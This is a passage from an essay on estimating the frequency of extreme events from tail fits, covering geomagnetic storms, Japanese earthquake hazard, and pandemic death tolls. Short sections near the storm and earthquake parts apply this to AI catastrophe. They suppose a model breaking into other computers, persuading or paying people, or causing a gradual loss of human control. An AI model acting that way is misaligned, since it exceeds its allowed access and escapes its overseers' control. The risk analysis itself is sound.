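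Simple consistency checks can still catch errors. If storms follow a power law, a histogram of their strengths on logarithmic axes should be steeper by 1 than the plot of how many storms exceed each strength. Parrott measured the slopes in Riley's graphs and found them nearly equal for three of the four data sets. Uneven bin widths could explain the similar slopes, but Riley's paper describes the bins for solar flares as equally wide. In the fourth data set, which covers storms, the slopes differed by about 0.7, closer to the expected 1.

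### Why the published estimates disagree

The main estimates are easier to compare as the chance of at least one Carrington-class storm in a decade. Love, Rigler and colleagues give 1.13 storms per century, or 10.7% per decade by the Poisson formula. *Using the aa Index Over the Last 14 Solar Cycles* (Chapman, Horne and Watkins, 2020) gives 0.7% a year, or 6.8% per decade. *Extreme geomagnetic storms* (Riley and Love, 2017) fits both a power law and a lognormal. *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic “Big One”* (Roodman, 2017) revises the estimate from two years earlier.

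| Study | Tail | Chance per decade | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riley, 2012 | Power law | 12% | None given |
| Love, Rigler and colleagues, 2015 | Lognormal | 10.7% | 4.1% to 21.4% |
| Roodman, 2015, for comparison only | Power law | 17.6% | 9.4% to 31.8% |
| Roodman, 2015 | Generalized Pareto | 0.33% | 0% to 4.0% |
| Riley and Love, 2017 | Power law | 10.3% | 0.9% to 18.7% |
| Riley and Love, 2017 | Lognormal | 3.0% | 0.6% to 9.0% |
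| Roodman, 2017 | Generalized Pareto, corrected | 0.70% | 0% to 11.6% |
| Chapman and colleagues, 2020 | Exponential | 6.8% | None given for the chance |

Roodman's two results from 2015 show most clearly how much the choice of tail matters. Both use the same 373 storms, yet the power law gives a chance of a superstorm 53 times as high as the generalized Pareto distribution does. On logarithmic axes, the storms follow a straight line up to about 300 nT and then bend downwards. The generalized Pareto curve can follow that bend, but the power law must stay straight, so it mostly reflects the many weak storms and overestimates how often strong ones occur.

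The shape of the tail can't explain every gap between estimates. The 10.7% and 3.0% estimates are both lognormal, so the difference must come from the choice of storms or the fitting method. Riley and Love warn that their results depend crucially on how they define an extreme event, which data they use and how they estimate the parameters.

Some of the spread may even come from arithmetic errors. Parrott put Riley's published inputs into Riley's formula and got 27% with a threshold of 121 nT, which the graphs seem to show, and 16% with a threshold of 100 nT, whereas Riley published 12%.

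Chapman and colleagues' main change was to use a longer record, the aa index, which combines readings from two observatories on opposite sides of the world and goes back to 1868. The index records very strong disturbances only coarsely, so they averaged the top 0.5% of readings in each year and compared that average with the year's lowest Dst over the five solar cycles for which both exist. They used this relationship to estimate the strongest storm in each of 150 years. They then fitted an exponential tail to the 100 highest values, which put the 1-in-151-year storm at 809 nT, with a range of 663 to 955 nT.

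Their exponential falls far more slowly than the one in the worked example, with storms becoming ten times rarer for every 336 nT or so of added strength, compared with 150 nT in the example. Two analysts who both fit an exponential tail can therefore still get very different probabilities for a storm like Carrington. Their figure of 0.7% a year is for a storm of about 809 nT. At 850 nT, their fitted line gives about 0.5% a year, or 5% per decade. Using the longer record also loses some accuracy, since 2003 ranks as a more active year than 1989 in the aa data, although the 1989 storm was stronger by Dst.

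In *Extreme-event magnetic storm probabilities derived from rank statistics of historical Dst intensities*, Love (2021) lengthened the record another way, by reconstructing the Dst values of strong storms back to 1902. The estimated 100-year storm rose from 542 nT in Love's 2019 study to 663 nT. PreventionWeb's *The chance of storms just doubled* reported that powerful storms might be twice as likely as researchers had thought. Part of the rise may be due to the different curves Love fitted in the two studies, but the longer record also includes the May 1921 storm, which was stronger than any since 1957.

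The storms of 1859 and 1921 are a good test of Roodman's estimate because his fit didn't use them. Hayakawa and colleagues put both above 850 nT. If the true chance of such a storm were 0.70% per decade, there would be less than a 1% chance of two or more in the 19 decades since systematic magnetic measurements began. At 11.6%, the top of Roodman's interval, we would expect about 2.3. Unless the reconstructions are too high, the true chance is probably several per cent per decade, which is in the upper part of his interval and close to the result from direct counting.

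### Intervals that are too narrow

Roodman revised the estimate because of a problem with small samples. Many standard formulas for confidence intervals assume that an estimate would follow a bell curve if the analyst could repeat the study many times. That assumption works well for large samples, but for rare events the sample must be much larger before the bell curve appears. If a coin lands heads 1% of the time, the number of heads in 100 tosses still has a lopsided distribution, because it will often be zero or one and can never be negative.

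To see how much this matters, Roodman generated millions of artificial storm records from distributions with a known 100-year storm, then calculated a 95% interval for each in several ways. Most methods produced intervals that contained the true value only 85% to 90% of the time, so they missed two or three times as often as they should have. Several used the bootstrap, in which the analyst fits the curve to many resampled versions of the data and measures how much the results vary. Resampling cannot add a type of storm that was missing from the original sample.

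An older method, the likelihood ratio test, performed best, with intervals that contained the true value about 95% of the time. For each candidate size of the 100-year storm, it finds the best-fitting curve consistent with that size. The candidate stays in the interval if this curve makes the data at least about 15% as probable as the best-fitting curve overall does. Because the method doesn't assume a symmetrical interval, the upper end can be far above the best estimate when the data cannot rule out a heavy tail.

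Applying this method to the real storms raised the top of the interval for another Carrington from 4.0% to 11.6% per decade, almost to Riley's 12%. The best estimate rose much less, from 0.33% to 0.70%, after a correction for the bias of maximum likelihood in small samples. *Bias and size corrections in extreme value modeling* (Roodman 2018) explains this bias. The change at the top of the interval matters more to a power company deciding whether to protect its transformers, because a 4% chance and an 11.6% chance could justify very different spending.

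Even these intervals depend on having chosen the right family of curves, so they don't account for the possibility that storms above 600 nT follow a pattern outside that family.

### How strong was the Carrington storm?

Every estimate in the table depends on the strength of the 1859 storm, which researchers have revised repeatedly. In *The extreme magnetic storm of 1–2 September 1859*, Tsurutani and colleagues (2003) put it at about 1,760 nT and considered the data on extreme storms too sparse to give a probability of another one. That figure matched the deepest single reading from the Colaba observatory in Bombay, but Dst is an hourly average. Other researchers averaged the Colaba readings over an hour and got about 850 nT, which became the usual target for tail fits.

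In a 2024 paper, Love and colleagues reconsidered the readings. Observers at Colaba measured the field by eye, normally once an hour and more often during storms. Their deepest reading, equivalent to a disturbance of 1,821 nT, came just after an unexplained gap in the measurements. Judging by modern storms, only about one in a million storms as strong as Carrington would produce a local reading that extreme. Electric currents that Dst is not meant to measure may have affected the instrument, or the reading may be wrong. The storm's most likely strength is 964 nT with that reading included (68% interval 855 to 1,087 nT) and 866 nT without it (768 to 977 nT).

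The same paper works out what this does to the frequency, using a fit to storms since 1902:

- At 964 nT, the average wait between such storms is about 1,003 years, or a 1.0% chance per decade. The uncertainty in the storm's strength alone stretches the wait from 405 to 2,824 years.
- At 866 nT, the average wait is about 445 years, or a 2.2% chance per decade, with a range of 200 to 1,118 years.

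A single disputed reading from 1859 therefore changes the estimated frequency by more than a factor of two. The size of the effect depends on the tail assumed. In the worked example, raising the target from 850 to 964 nT lowers the chance per decade from 26% to 20% under the power law, but from 0.065% to 0.011% under the exponential.

A lower estimate of the Carrington storm's strength would imply a higher risk for power companies. The storm disrupted telegraphs around the world, whatever its Dst was. If 866 nT was enough to do that, we should expect similar disruption more often than if it took 964 nT.

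Love, Rigler and colleagues (2026), in *Interplanetary electric fields for extreme magnetic storms*, use 964 nT for a Carrington-class storm. They also find that magnetic storms grow less than proportionally as the electric field in the solar wind gets stronger. They estimate that the July 2012 eruption that missed Earth would have caused a storm of about 495 nT, with a range of 378 to 648 nT. Earlier modelling had put it at 1,150 to 1,182 nT, above most estimates for Carrington. If the new figure is right, the storm would probably have been weaker than that of March 1989. The paper also concludes that the solar wind conditions behind extreme storms are less exceptional than scientists had thought, so the lower estimate for 2012 doesn't make extreme storms less likely in general.

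### Looking for older storms in ice

Riley's 3% estimate came from nitrate spikes in a Greenland ice core, the kind of record that Love warned about. Parrott summarises later work by Eric Wolff and colleagues, who compared 14 cores from Greenland and Antarctica. Only the core behind Riley's data had a spike dated to 1859. Other Greenland cores had a spike in 1863 with the chemical signature of forest fires, and Wolff and colleagues think the 1859 spike is probably the same event, misdated.

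Mekhaldi, Paleari and colleagues (2026), in *36Cl concentrations from polar ice cores set new constraints*, looked for better evidence in polar ice. Energetic particles from the Sun create radioactive chlorine-36 and beryllium-10 in the atmosphere, and some of both ends up in the ice. The researchers measured both isotopes in two cores from Greenland and one from Antarctica and found no significant increase around 1859. They conclude that the Carrington eruption either sent no burst of solar particles to Earth or sent one at most about three times as large as the largest of the space age. The burst that left traces from 774 or 775 was about ten times as large as that limit.

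The missing spike doesn't cast doubt on the magnetic storm, because magnetic storms and particle events often occur separately. Mekhaldi and colleagues found that only ten of the 31 largest magnetic storms since 1957 came within five days of a major particle event. For the same reason, ice cores, tree rings and flares on other stars can't simply add thousands of years to the Dst record. A tail fitted to ancient particle events estimates how often particle events occur, not how often magnetic storms do.

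### The storm of May 2024

In May 2024, several coronal mass ejections merged on their way to Earth and caused the strongest magnetic storm in two decades, which reached 412 nT on the Dst index (*A Pileup of Coronal Mass Ejections Produced the Largest Geomagnetic Storm in Two Decades*, 2024). In *The Probability of the May 2024 Geomagnetic Superstorm*, Elvidge and Themens (2024) used extreme value theory to estimate that a storm of this size occurs about once in 12.5 years. Their estimate falls between those from the two tails in the worked example, which are about 5 years and 18 years.

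A storm of 412 nT is a poor test of estimates for 850 nT, though, because it lies within the range of storms analysts had already used to fit their curves. It is more useful for showing that a storm's rarity depends on how it is measured. Elvidge and Themens found that a storm lasting as long as this one comes once in 41 years. On SYM-H, an index similar to Dst but calculated every minute, it was the second strongest storm of the space age, at 518 nT, according to *Interplanetary Causes and Impacts of the 2024 May Superstorm on the Geosphere* (2024). An engineer worried about transformers overheating for hours might care more about duration than peak strength, and would then consider the storm three times rarer.

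### The conditions for a tail fit

A tail fit needs a single scale for events of all sizes and a record of every event above the threshold. Dst has provided both since 1957. A record that misses small events more often than large ones overstates the share of large events, so the fitted tail is too heavy. This is a serious problem for any hazard known mainly from news reports, since small failures are much less likely to make the news than disasters.

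The same process also has to produce both the ordinary events and the extreme ones. If the Carrington storm reached 850 nT, it fits the exponential tail that Chapman and colleagues fitted, but at 1,760 nT it would be far off the curve, which gives a storm that large only about one chance in 100,000 a year. They would then treat it as a "dragon king", an extreme event that arises from special conditions and does not follow the pattern of smaller ones. They think storms above about 1,000 nT are dragon kings, and suggest that it may take several interacting eruptions to cause one. If so, even a perfect fit to ordinary storms would underestimate the chance of the very largest.

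The process also has to stay the same over time, or the analyst has to model how it changes. Solar activity rises and falls over a cycle of about 11 years, and some cycles are much stronger than others. *The 2024 May event in the context of auroral activity over the past 375 yr* reports that extreme events occurred only when the magnetic field flowing out from the Sun exceeded a certain level, and in only 3.6% of the solar rotations above that level. A fit to several cycles gives an average that is too high for a quiet decade and too low for an active one. Riley and Love therefore warn that their estimates may be upper limits if the Sun is entering a quieter period.

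Finally, the event being estimated can't be too far beyond the data. An 850 nT storm is only 1.4 times as strong as the strongest one in the modern Dst record, yet published estimates of its frequency differ by a factor of 36. An AI catastrophe would be much further from anything on record, and there is no agreed scale for measuring the distance. Ordinary AI incidents could be measured in deaths or dollars, but neither measure would capture a gradual loss of human control that had not yet killed anyone or caused financial losses.

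## Setting an upper limit from physics: the largest earthquakes

Japan's official hazard map gave about magnitude 7.7 as the largest earthquake to expect off Tohoku, in the north-east of the country's main island. The earthquake that struck there on 11 March 2011 had a magnitude of 9.1. The earthquake and its tsunami killed nearly 20,000 people and did more than $300 billion of damage, according to *Tohoku Earthquake* (Kagan and Jackson, 2011).

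The error was larger than it looks on the logarithmic magnitude scale. Seismologists measure an earthquake's size by its seismic moment, which is the stiffness of the rock times the area of fault that slipped times the average distance it slipped. The magnitude m follows from the moment M in newton-metres:

m = ⅔ × (log₁₀ M − 9)

The earthquake was 1.4 magnitudes larger than the map allowed for, which means its moment was about 125 times as large (10^(1.5 × 1.4)).

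A power law fitted to past events can't prevent this kind of mistake. It gives some probability to an earthquake of any size, so the upper limit has to come from another source. Japan's mapmakers based their limit on history, but they would have gotten a better one from physics.

### Why the expected earthquake was too small

*Reconstruction of the 869 Jogan tsunami* (Okamura, 2012) explains that the government's evaluations assumed that great earthquakes recur in roughly the same place and at roughly the same size. Under that assumption, the largest past earthquake is also the largest future one. But seismometers have been running for only about a hundred years, and Japan's written records are good enough to judge earthquakes' sizes only from 1603 onwards. Along most of the Tohoku coast, the earthquakes in those records had magnitudes of 7 to 8.

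The "characteristic earthquake" model made this short history look sufficient. In this model, a fault consists of fixed segments that break separately, so the length of a segment limits the size of its earthquakes. Kagan and Jackson had reported serious problems with the model in 1991. Lay and Kanamori (2011) report in *Insights from the great 2011 Japan earthquake* that many parts of the fault failed together in 2011, in a cascade that no hazard model for the region had anticipated.

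Seismologists also misjudged where strain was building. Satellite positioning stations on land showed that the plates were stuck together along the deeper part of the fault, but most studies assumed that the shallow part, far offshore, was creeping without storing strain. In 2011 the shallow part slipped by about 40 metres on average. Seabed instruments had only just begun to show that strain was building there, and Lay and Kanamori think a few more years of these measurements would probably have made the danger clearer.

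Some researchers had allowed for magnitudes above 7.7. Kagan and Jackson list earlier estimates for the area of up to about 8.5, but even an 8.5 earthquake has only an eighth of the seismic moment of a 9.1.

### Where the Gutenberg–Richter law has to stop

The frequencies of small and moderate earthquakes follow the Gutenberg–Richter law. If N(m) is the number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more, then

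log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

The constant a reflects how active the region is. The slope b is close to 1 nearly everywhere, so earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. In terms of moment, the law is a power law with exponent β = ⅔b, or about ⅔.

The Gutenberg-Richter law can't hold for all sizes. Under it, a magnitude 9 earthquake is ten times rarer than a magnitude 8 but has 32 times the seismic moment, so over a long period the 9s release about three times as much moment as the 8s. The 10s would release three times as much as the 9s, and so on without limit. Because the plates supply only a finite amount of motion, earthquakes above some magnitude must be rarer than the law predicts.

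Seismologists model the drop in two ways. The truncated form follows the power law up to a maximum moment and allows nothing beyond it. The tapered form multiplies the power law by an exponential:

N(M) = N(Mₜ) × (Mₜ/M)^β × exp((Mₜ − M)/M_c)

Here Mₜ is the smallest moment for which the catalogue is complete, and M_c is the corner moment. The corner magnitude is M_c converted to the magnitude scale. At the corner, earthquakes are 37% as frequent as the plain law predicts. At 0.4 magnitudes above the corner, where the moment is four times M_c, they are only 2% as frequent. Kagan and Jackson prefer the term "corner" because they see no scientific evidence that any figure is a true maximum.

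### What a catalogue of earthquakes can settle

The largest earthquake on record is a poor guide to the largest possible one, because the record may be shorter than the time between the largest events. If magnitude 9 earthquakes hit Tohoku once every 350 years on average, the Poisson formula gives a 91% chance that a 34-year catalogue contains none, and a 32% chance that even a 400-year record contains none.

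Kagan and Jackson compared 18 subduction zones, the regions where one plate slides beneath another. In a catalogue for 1977 to mid-1995, the largest earthquake in each zone averaged magnitude 7.7. Extending the catalogue to 2010 raised the average to 8.0. In a separate catalogue for 1900–1976, the average was 8.2. The recorded maximum rises as data accumulate and cannot fall.

Fitting a tapered curve uses more of the data, but it still doesn't set an upper limit. For the zone that runs from Japan to Kamchatka, Kagan and Jackson had 425 earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more from 1977 to 2010. The best fit put the corner magnitude at 8.7, with a 95% lower limit of about 8.2 and no upper limit. A very low corner would make the largest recorded earthquakes nearly impossible, so the data rule it out. Raising the corner from 9 to 10 or 11 only affects earthquakes too rare to show up in 34 years,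 so the curve fits the data about equally well.

The lower limit was still useful. It was 8.2, above the hazard map's 7.7, and anyone with the catalogue could have calculated it before March 2011.

*Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts During the Tohoku Sequence* (Kagan and Jackson, 2012) reports that the same fit was far less stable for the Tohoku area alone. With data from before 2011, the corner magnitude was 7.8, just above the largest earthquake in the catalogue. Adding the 2011 earthquake raised it to 10.97. By the paper's scaling of fault length with size, an earthquake that large would need a rupture about 6,400 km long, more than twice the length of the whole zone from Japan to Kamchatka.

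Zöller, Holschneider and colleagues (2014), in *The Largest Expected Earthquake Magnitudes in Japan*, also note that the confidence interval for the absolute maximum magnitude estimated from a catalogue usually extends to infinity. They get much more informative results by estimating the largest earthquake in a fixed future period, which depends mainly on the rate of earthquakes and the slope of the law. They put the chance of a magnitude 9 or larger somewhere in Japan at about 20% in any 30 years. Cutting the distribution off at magnitude 10 hardly changed their results, so someone planning for the next few decades may not need to know the absolute maximum.

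### The moment budget

To find the upper end, Kagan and Jackson start from the motion of the plates. Where two plates stick together, the rock bends and stores strain, and over many centuries earthquakes have to release as much as the plates supply. The yearly supply of moment is

supply = χ × μ × W × L × u

L is the length of the plate boundary, W is the width of the zone that breaks in earthquakes, u is the speed at which the plates move past each other, and μ is the stiffness of the rock. The coupling χ is the share of the motion that occurs in earthquakes rather than silent creep. For about 620 km of boundary off Tohoku, the supply is 1.76 × 10²⁰ newton-metres a year.

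That number alone casts doubt on the hazard map. An earthquake of magnitude 7.7 has a moment of about 3.5 × 10²⁰ newton-metres, or two years' supply. If nothing larger could happen in Tohoku, releasing the supply would take the equivalent of one such earthquake every two years. From 1977 to 2010, all the region's earthquakes released only 18% of the supply. Either the plates were creeping much more than Kagan and Jackson assumed, or larger earthquakes had to make up the difference.

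The next two inputs, a rate and a slope, come from small earthquakes. The Tohoku catalogue has 109 earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more in 34 years, which gives a rate α of 3.2 a year above a threshold moment Mₜ of 5 × 10¹⁷. Their relative sizes give a slope β of 0.64.

The last step is to find the corner at which average release equals supply. For the version of the taper that Kagan and Jackson use here, called the gamma distribution, the equation is

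supply = α × Mₜ^β × β/(1 − β) × Γ(2 − β) × M_c^(1 − β)

Γ is a standard mathematical function, equal to about 0.89 here. Everything except M_c is now known, so we can solve for it:

M_c = [supply × (1 − β) / (α × Mₜ^β × β × Γ(2 − β))]^(1/(1 − β))

These rounded inputs give a corner magnitude of about 9.2, and Kagan and Jackson's published figure is 9.26. The truncated form leaves out the Γ factor and gives a maximum of about 9.1. Adding the 2011 earthquake to the data barely changed the budget estimate, but it did change the purely statistical estimate.

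Kagan and Jackson conclude that the corner magnitude is between about 9.0 and 9.7 for all subduction zones. The differences between zones are no larger than chance would produce, so a great earthquake in one zone is evidence that the others could have one too. The magnitude 9 Kamchatka earthquake of 1952, for example, happened in the same large zone as the Tohoku earthquake.

### How far to trust the answer

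The budget's weak point is that the corner moment scales with the supply raised to the power 1/(1 − β), which is 3 when β is ⅔. Doubling the supply therefore multiplies the corner moment by eight and raises the corner magnitude by 0.6. The inputs are uncertain by roughly a factor of two. Estimates of the zone's width W run from 30 to 104 km, of the coupling χ from 50% to 100%, and of the rock's stiffness μ from 30 to 49 gigapascals. In 1997 Kagan used a narrow zone, soft rock and full coupling, and got a corner magnitude of 8.6 for subduction zones as a group. The later calculation used a wide zone, stiff rock and half coupling, and got 9.36, about 14 times the moment.

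Coupling may be especially hard to estimate if it changes over time, because a few decades of measurements might then give a misleading long-run average. South China Morning Post's *Japan’s deadliest fault line shifts, frustrating megaquake forecasts* (2026) reports on a seabed study that found the locked zone of the Nankai Trough, another subduction zone off Japan, to be far more changeable than scientists had believed.

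The count of small earthquakes can mislead too. More small earthquakes use up more of the budget, which leaves less for large ones and lowers the corner. Aftershocks of the 2004 Sumatra earthquake more than tripled the yearly count in that zone and cut the estimated corner by about 0.9. A drop in the estimated upper limit is hard to take seriously right after one of the largest earthquakes ever recorded.

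Kagan and Jackson wrote their paper after the Tohoku earthquake, so hindsight may have influenced it, but the 8.6 dates from 1997, and Bird and Kagan published a corner magnitude of about 9.6 for subduction zones in 2004. Even an 8.6 has 22 times the moment of a 7.7. The moment budget could not distinguish an 8.6 from a 9.6, but it was precise enough to show that 7.7 was far too low.

The 2004 estimates were also close to the observed frequency. They imply about 5.2 earthquakes of magnitude 9 or more per century worldwide, and five occurred in the past hundred years. Kagan and Jackson sensibly call such a close match a coincidence.

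Predictions beyond the largest recorded earthquakes are much less reliable. Kagan and Jackson estimate that a magnitude 10 earthquake might happen somewhere in the world about every 475 years, but they assume a corner magnitude of 10.0, near the top of the plausible range. With their source's best estimate of 9.58, the same formula gives about 12,500 years.

Kagan and Jackson estimate that Tohoku itself has a magnitude 9 earthquake every 300 to 400 years. The historical record is only just compatible with this. If no such earthquake happened between 869 and 2011, the rule of three applied to those 1,142 years gives an upper limit of one every 380 years or so. Kagan and Jackson reply that the record may have missed one, and that an earthquake in 1611 may have been as large as the one in 2011. The Japanese government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion gives a longer average interval,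 about 550 to 600 years, in its annual forecast update, *長期評価による地震発生確率値の更新について* (2026).

The government's model assumes that the 2011 earthquake released the strain, so it puts the chance of another magnitude 9 there in the next 30 years at almost zero. Kagan and Jackson think this is mistaken, because one large earthquake is often soon followed by another in the same area. If magnitude 9 earthquakes occurred there at a constant rate of one in 350 years, the 30-year chance would be about 8%.

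### The warning in the sand

Tohoku also had physical evidence of a giant tsunami. A court chronicle describes the Jogan earthquake of 869 and a sea flood that reached far inland. Okamura's group at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology dug for the sand the flood left behind and found it on the Sendai plain, 4 km or more from today's coast. Other layers suggested that such floods came roughly every 500 years.

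The group then simulated different earthquakes to see which would flood all the places where the sand was found. A magnitude 8.4 earthquake, with 7 metres of slip on a fault 200 km long and 100 km wide, was enough. This magnitude was a lower limit, because water can run further inland than the sand it carries. In 2011 it went 1 to 2 km further. On the Sendai plain, the earlier tsunami flooded much the same area as the 2011 one, even though the estimated magnitude of its earthquake was well below the 9.1 of 2011. The sand was therefore a better guide for coastal planners than the magnitude derived from it.

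Okamura's institute sent these results to the government's earthquake headquarters in spring 2010, and the official evaluation was nearly finished in March 2011. The Japan Times' *Tsunami alert softened days before 311* (2012) reports that on 3 March, staff from three utilities with nuclear plants asked officials to change the draft to avoid giving the impression that earthquakes like Jogan had happened repeatedly. A few days later, before the earthquake struck on 11 March, the ministry revised the text to call for "further study" because the data were insufficient.

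One of the three utilities was Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant. *Nuclear industry ignored threat of tsunami on eve of 3/11* reports that TEPCO had projected a tsunami of more than 10 metres, enough to flood the site, but put off safeguards because the estimate contained several assumptions. A company chronology in Nuclear Engineering International shows that TEPCO raised its tsunami defences to between 5.4 and 6.1 metres in 2009 and then surveyed sediments itself. The tsunami that hit the plant in 2011 was more than 14 metres high.

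TEPCO was right that its projection depended on assumptions. But the lower figure depended on the assumption that a short record contained the worst case, and TEPCO did not hold that assumption to the same standard.

### Two probabilities for one earthquake

Even a good estimate of the strain on a fault doesn't tell us when it will break. The Nankai Trough, off Japan's Pacific coast south-west of Tokyo, has produced at least nine great earthquakes since 684, most recently in 1946. The government estimates that the next one could kill up to 298,000 people. Until September 2025, the government put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 to 9 there within 30 years at about 80%. The revised forecast, *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について* (Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, 2025), gives two separate ranges, 60–90% or more and 20–50%.

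In both models, strain builds up unevenly until the fault slips. The model behind the lower range assumes that every earthquake releases the same amount of strain. It uses only the dates of the six earthquakes since 1361, which give an average interval of about 117 years. A Poisson model with that average would give a 23% chance in 30 years, regardless of when the last earthquake happened.

In the model behind the higher range, the release can vary, so a smaller slip means a shorter wait. The model uses the uplift of the harbour at Murotsu as its measure of slip. The 1707 earthquake lifted the harbour by about 1.8 metres, and the next earthquake came 147 years later. The 1854 earthquake lifted it by about 1.1 metres, and the next came about 91 years later. Since the 1946 uplift was only about 1.0 metre, the model predicts another short wait, and about 80 years have already passed. The link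 between uplift and waiting time is based on two completed intervals, and the two older uplifts are each uncertain by about half a metre.

The headquarters concluded that there was no scientific basis for ranking the two models. For its 2013 edition, it had also calculated a lower range, of 10–30%, but reported it only in the explanatory notes. JST's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025) warns against merging the new ranges into "20–90%", because they come from separate calculations. Each range is a 70% credible interval, so even if its model is right, there is a 30% chance that the true figure lies outside it.

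The disagreement matters most for the near future. In the January 2026 update, the chance within ten years ranges from almost zero to 40% under one model and from 0.2% to 10% under the other. Over a century, both models give a chance of about 90% or more.

Tokyo Weekender reported that the mayor of Shizuoka called the pair of figures "extremely confusing". The headquarters advises officials who need a number to stress the higher range, on the principle of acting when in doubt. This policy is reasonable for a hazard this deadly, but it is based on the harm of being unprepared and gives no reason to think the higher range is more accurate. A single figure of 80% was easier to understand, but it left out a disagreement that had existed since at least 2013.

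### Looking for a conserved quantity in AI

The moment budget works because plates add strain at a measurable rate, only slip removes it, and a fixed formula turns slip into the size of an earthquake. Nothing known about AI has these properties. A long quiet spell might make people careless and lead them to hand more decisions to AI, but nobody can measure that build-up or say how much an incident would reduce it. Without a known total that the harm from all failures must add up to, we can't calculate the size of the largest AI failure from the frequency of small ones.

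AI does have limits on capacity. These are weaker than a budget because they limit how much can happen at once, but not how often. They could still be useful if they ruled out some of the worst outcomes.

Computing power is the easiest to measure, since AI models run on physical chips that need electricity. The world's stock of chips limits how many models can run, how fast they can work and how quickly anyone can train new ones, but not how much harm each calculation can do. A model might need very little computation to write usable instructions for a biological weapon, or to send one wrong command to a power grid. No constant converts computation into damage the way the stiffness of rock converts slip into moment. The limit can also rise without any new chips, because the same hardware can run twice as many copies of a model if developers halve the computation it needs.

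The number of running copies is a better guide to harms that take a lot of work. Suppose a million copies of a model each hold one hour-long conversation at a time. They could hold 24 million conversations a day, so they would need almost a year to speak to all eight billion people once. That limits the speed of a campaign to persuade people one by one, and gives others time to notice it. But the limit fails if the harm spreads by itself, as when people pass on a false story or a computer virus copies itself. It also fails if a model can gain access to more computers. The relevant number is then how many copies could run on all the hardware it can reach.

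Counting the copies of one product would also miss failures that affect several products at once. Many products can run on the same underlying model, so one flaw could make them all fail together. An analyst who assumes that failures will stay within one product makes much the same mistake as the seismologists who assumed that fault segments would break one at a time.

For at least some large AI incidents, the firmest limit comes from which physical systems the model can control. If a model controls the valves of one chemical plant and nothing else, the direct release cannot exceed what the plant holds. An engineer can calculate this limit without knowing how the model works or how often it fails. But the limit holds only if the model is really isolated. A model that can send messages may persuade or pay people to do what it can't do itself, and one that can break into other computers may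 gain control of other plants. Both abilities may improve with the next model, so the engineer would have to check the limit again whenever the model or its connections change.

Physical limits on an AI catastrophe are too loose to help much. A model with wide access to computers and people could affect most of what those computers and people control. The remaining limits, such as the world's population as a limit on deaths, are too high to rule out a catastrophe.

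## When the average does not settle and the hazard changes: pandemics

The world's population is the only firm limit on how many people a pandemic could kill. Health planners still want an average death toll, because they have to decide how much prevention is worth compared with, say, safer roads. Road deaths change slowly from year to year, so a decade of records gives a good average. Pandemics are much harder to average because a handful of them cause most of the deaths, and because both the diseases and people's defences against them have changed greatly over the centuries.

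### An average that keeps rising

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected data on 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median death toll is 76,000, but the mean is 4.9 million. They put the Black Death at 137.5 million deaths, 39% of the total. The Black Death, the plague of Justinian, the 1918 influenza and HIV/AIDS together account for 82%.

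Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, the family Roodman used for magnetic storms, to the 25 epidemics that killed about 200,000 people or more. They estimated a tail index ξ of 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. A distribution with a ξ of 1 or more has an infinite mean.

The average does not settle because a ξ of 1.62 makes the far tail a power law with exponent 1/1.62, or about 0.62. Epidemics ten times as deadly are only about four times rarer (10^0.62), so those that kill 100 million to 1 billion people cause about 2.4 times as many deaths in the long run as those that kill 10 to 100 million. Those that kill 1 to 10 billion cause 2.4 times as many again, and the total grows without limit. If the exponent were above 1, each step up would add fewer deaths than the one before, and the total would settle. The Gutenberg–Richter law has the same problem with seismic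 moment, so it cannot hold for arbitrarily large earthquakes.

The average of the recorded death tolls tends to rise as the record grows, because a longer record is more likely to include a much worse epidemic. If ξ is 1.62, doubling the number of epidemics typically multiplies the average by about 1.5. Excluding the Black Death alone lowers the average for the 25 largest epidemics from 13.9 million deaths to 8.8 million.

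The evidence for an infinite mean is weaker than it looks, because the estimate of 1.62 is only 1.2 standard errors above 1. Cirillo and Taleb concede that more data might make the mean finite, though they think the sample average would still be unreliable.

They also tested how much their result depends on doubtful data. In one test they randomly changed every death toll by up to 20%, and in another they deleted up to seven epidemics. They ran each test 10,000 times, and ξ consistently stayed above 1. But 20% is a small error for a historical death toll. Estimates of deaths from the 1918 influenza in their own sources range from 17 million to 100 million. The data also stop in April 2020, when COVID-19 had killed an estimated 133,500 people, so the deadliest respiratory pandemic in a century fell below their threshold.

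### The world's population as a ceiling

No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean must be finite. To build this into the estimate, Cirillo and Taleb replace each death toll Y with a transformed value Z:

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

L is the smallest death toll under study, and H is the world's population, set at 7.7 billion. The transformation hardly changes the death toll of any recorded epidemic. Even the Black Death's toll rises only from 137.5 million to 138.7 million. But as Y approaches H, Z goes to infinity.

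They then fit the tail to Z, which has no ceiling, and convert the results back into deaths. A Z of 7.7 billion becomes 4.9 billion deaths, and a Z of 77 billion becomes the death of all but about 350,000 people. However large Z is, the death toll stays below 7.7 billion, so the mean is finite.

This gives a mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, almost 1.5 times the sample mean of 13.9 million. Cirillo and Taleb call it a "shadow" mean because it includes epidemics worse than any in the data. The mean for all epidemics above 1,000 deaths rises from 4.9 million to 7 million. They conclude that planners who rely on the sample mean will underestimate the risk.

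The 20.1 million figure also depends on the value used for the scale of the tail. Cirillo and Taleb use one adjusted to represent all 72 epidemics. With the scale they fitted to the 25 largest, the same formula gives about 57 million.

### One data set, many averages

A curve with a finite mean also fits the same epidemics. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, fitted a lognormal starting at 1,000 deaths and found that it describes all 72 epidemics well. A power law was acceptable only above about 33,000 deaths.

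If the tail were a true power law, its exponent would stay about the same wherever the fit began. Corral got 0.34 when starting at 33,000 deaths, 0.45 when starting at 360,000, and more than 1, which would imply a finite mean, at the highest thresholds. Fitting a power law to lognormal data produces this kind of drift. For the 21 largest epidemics, a statistical test selects the power law because it fits about as well as the lognormal and is simpler. But when Corral generated artificial epidemics from a lognormal, the test selected a power law for the largest of those too.

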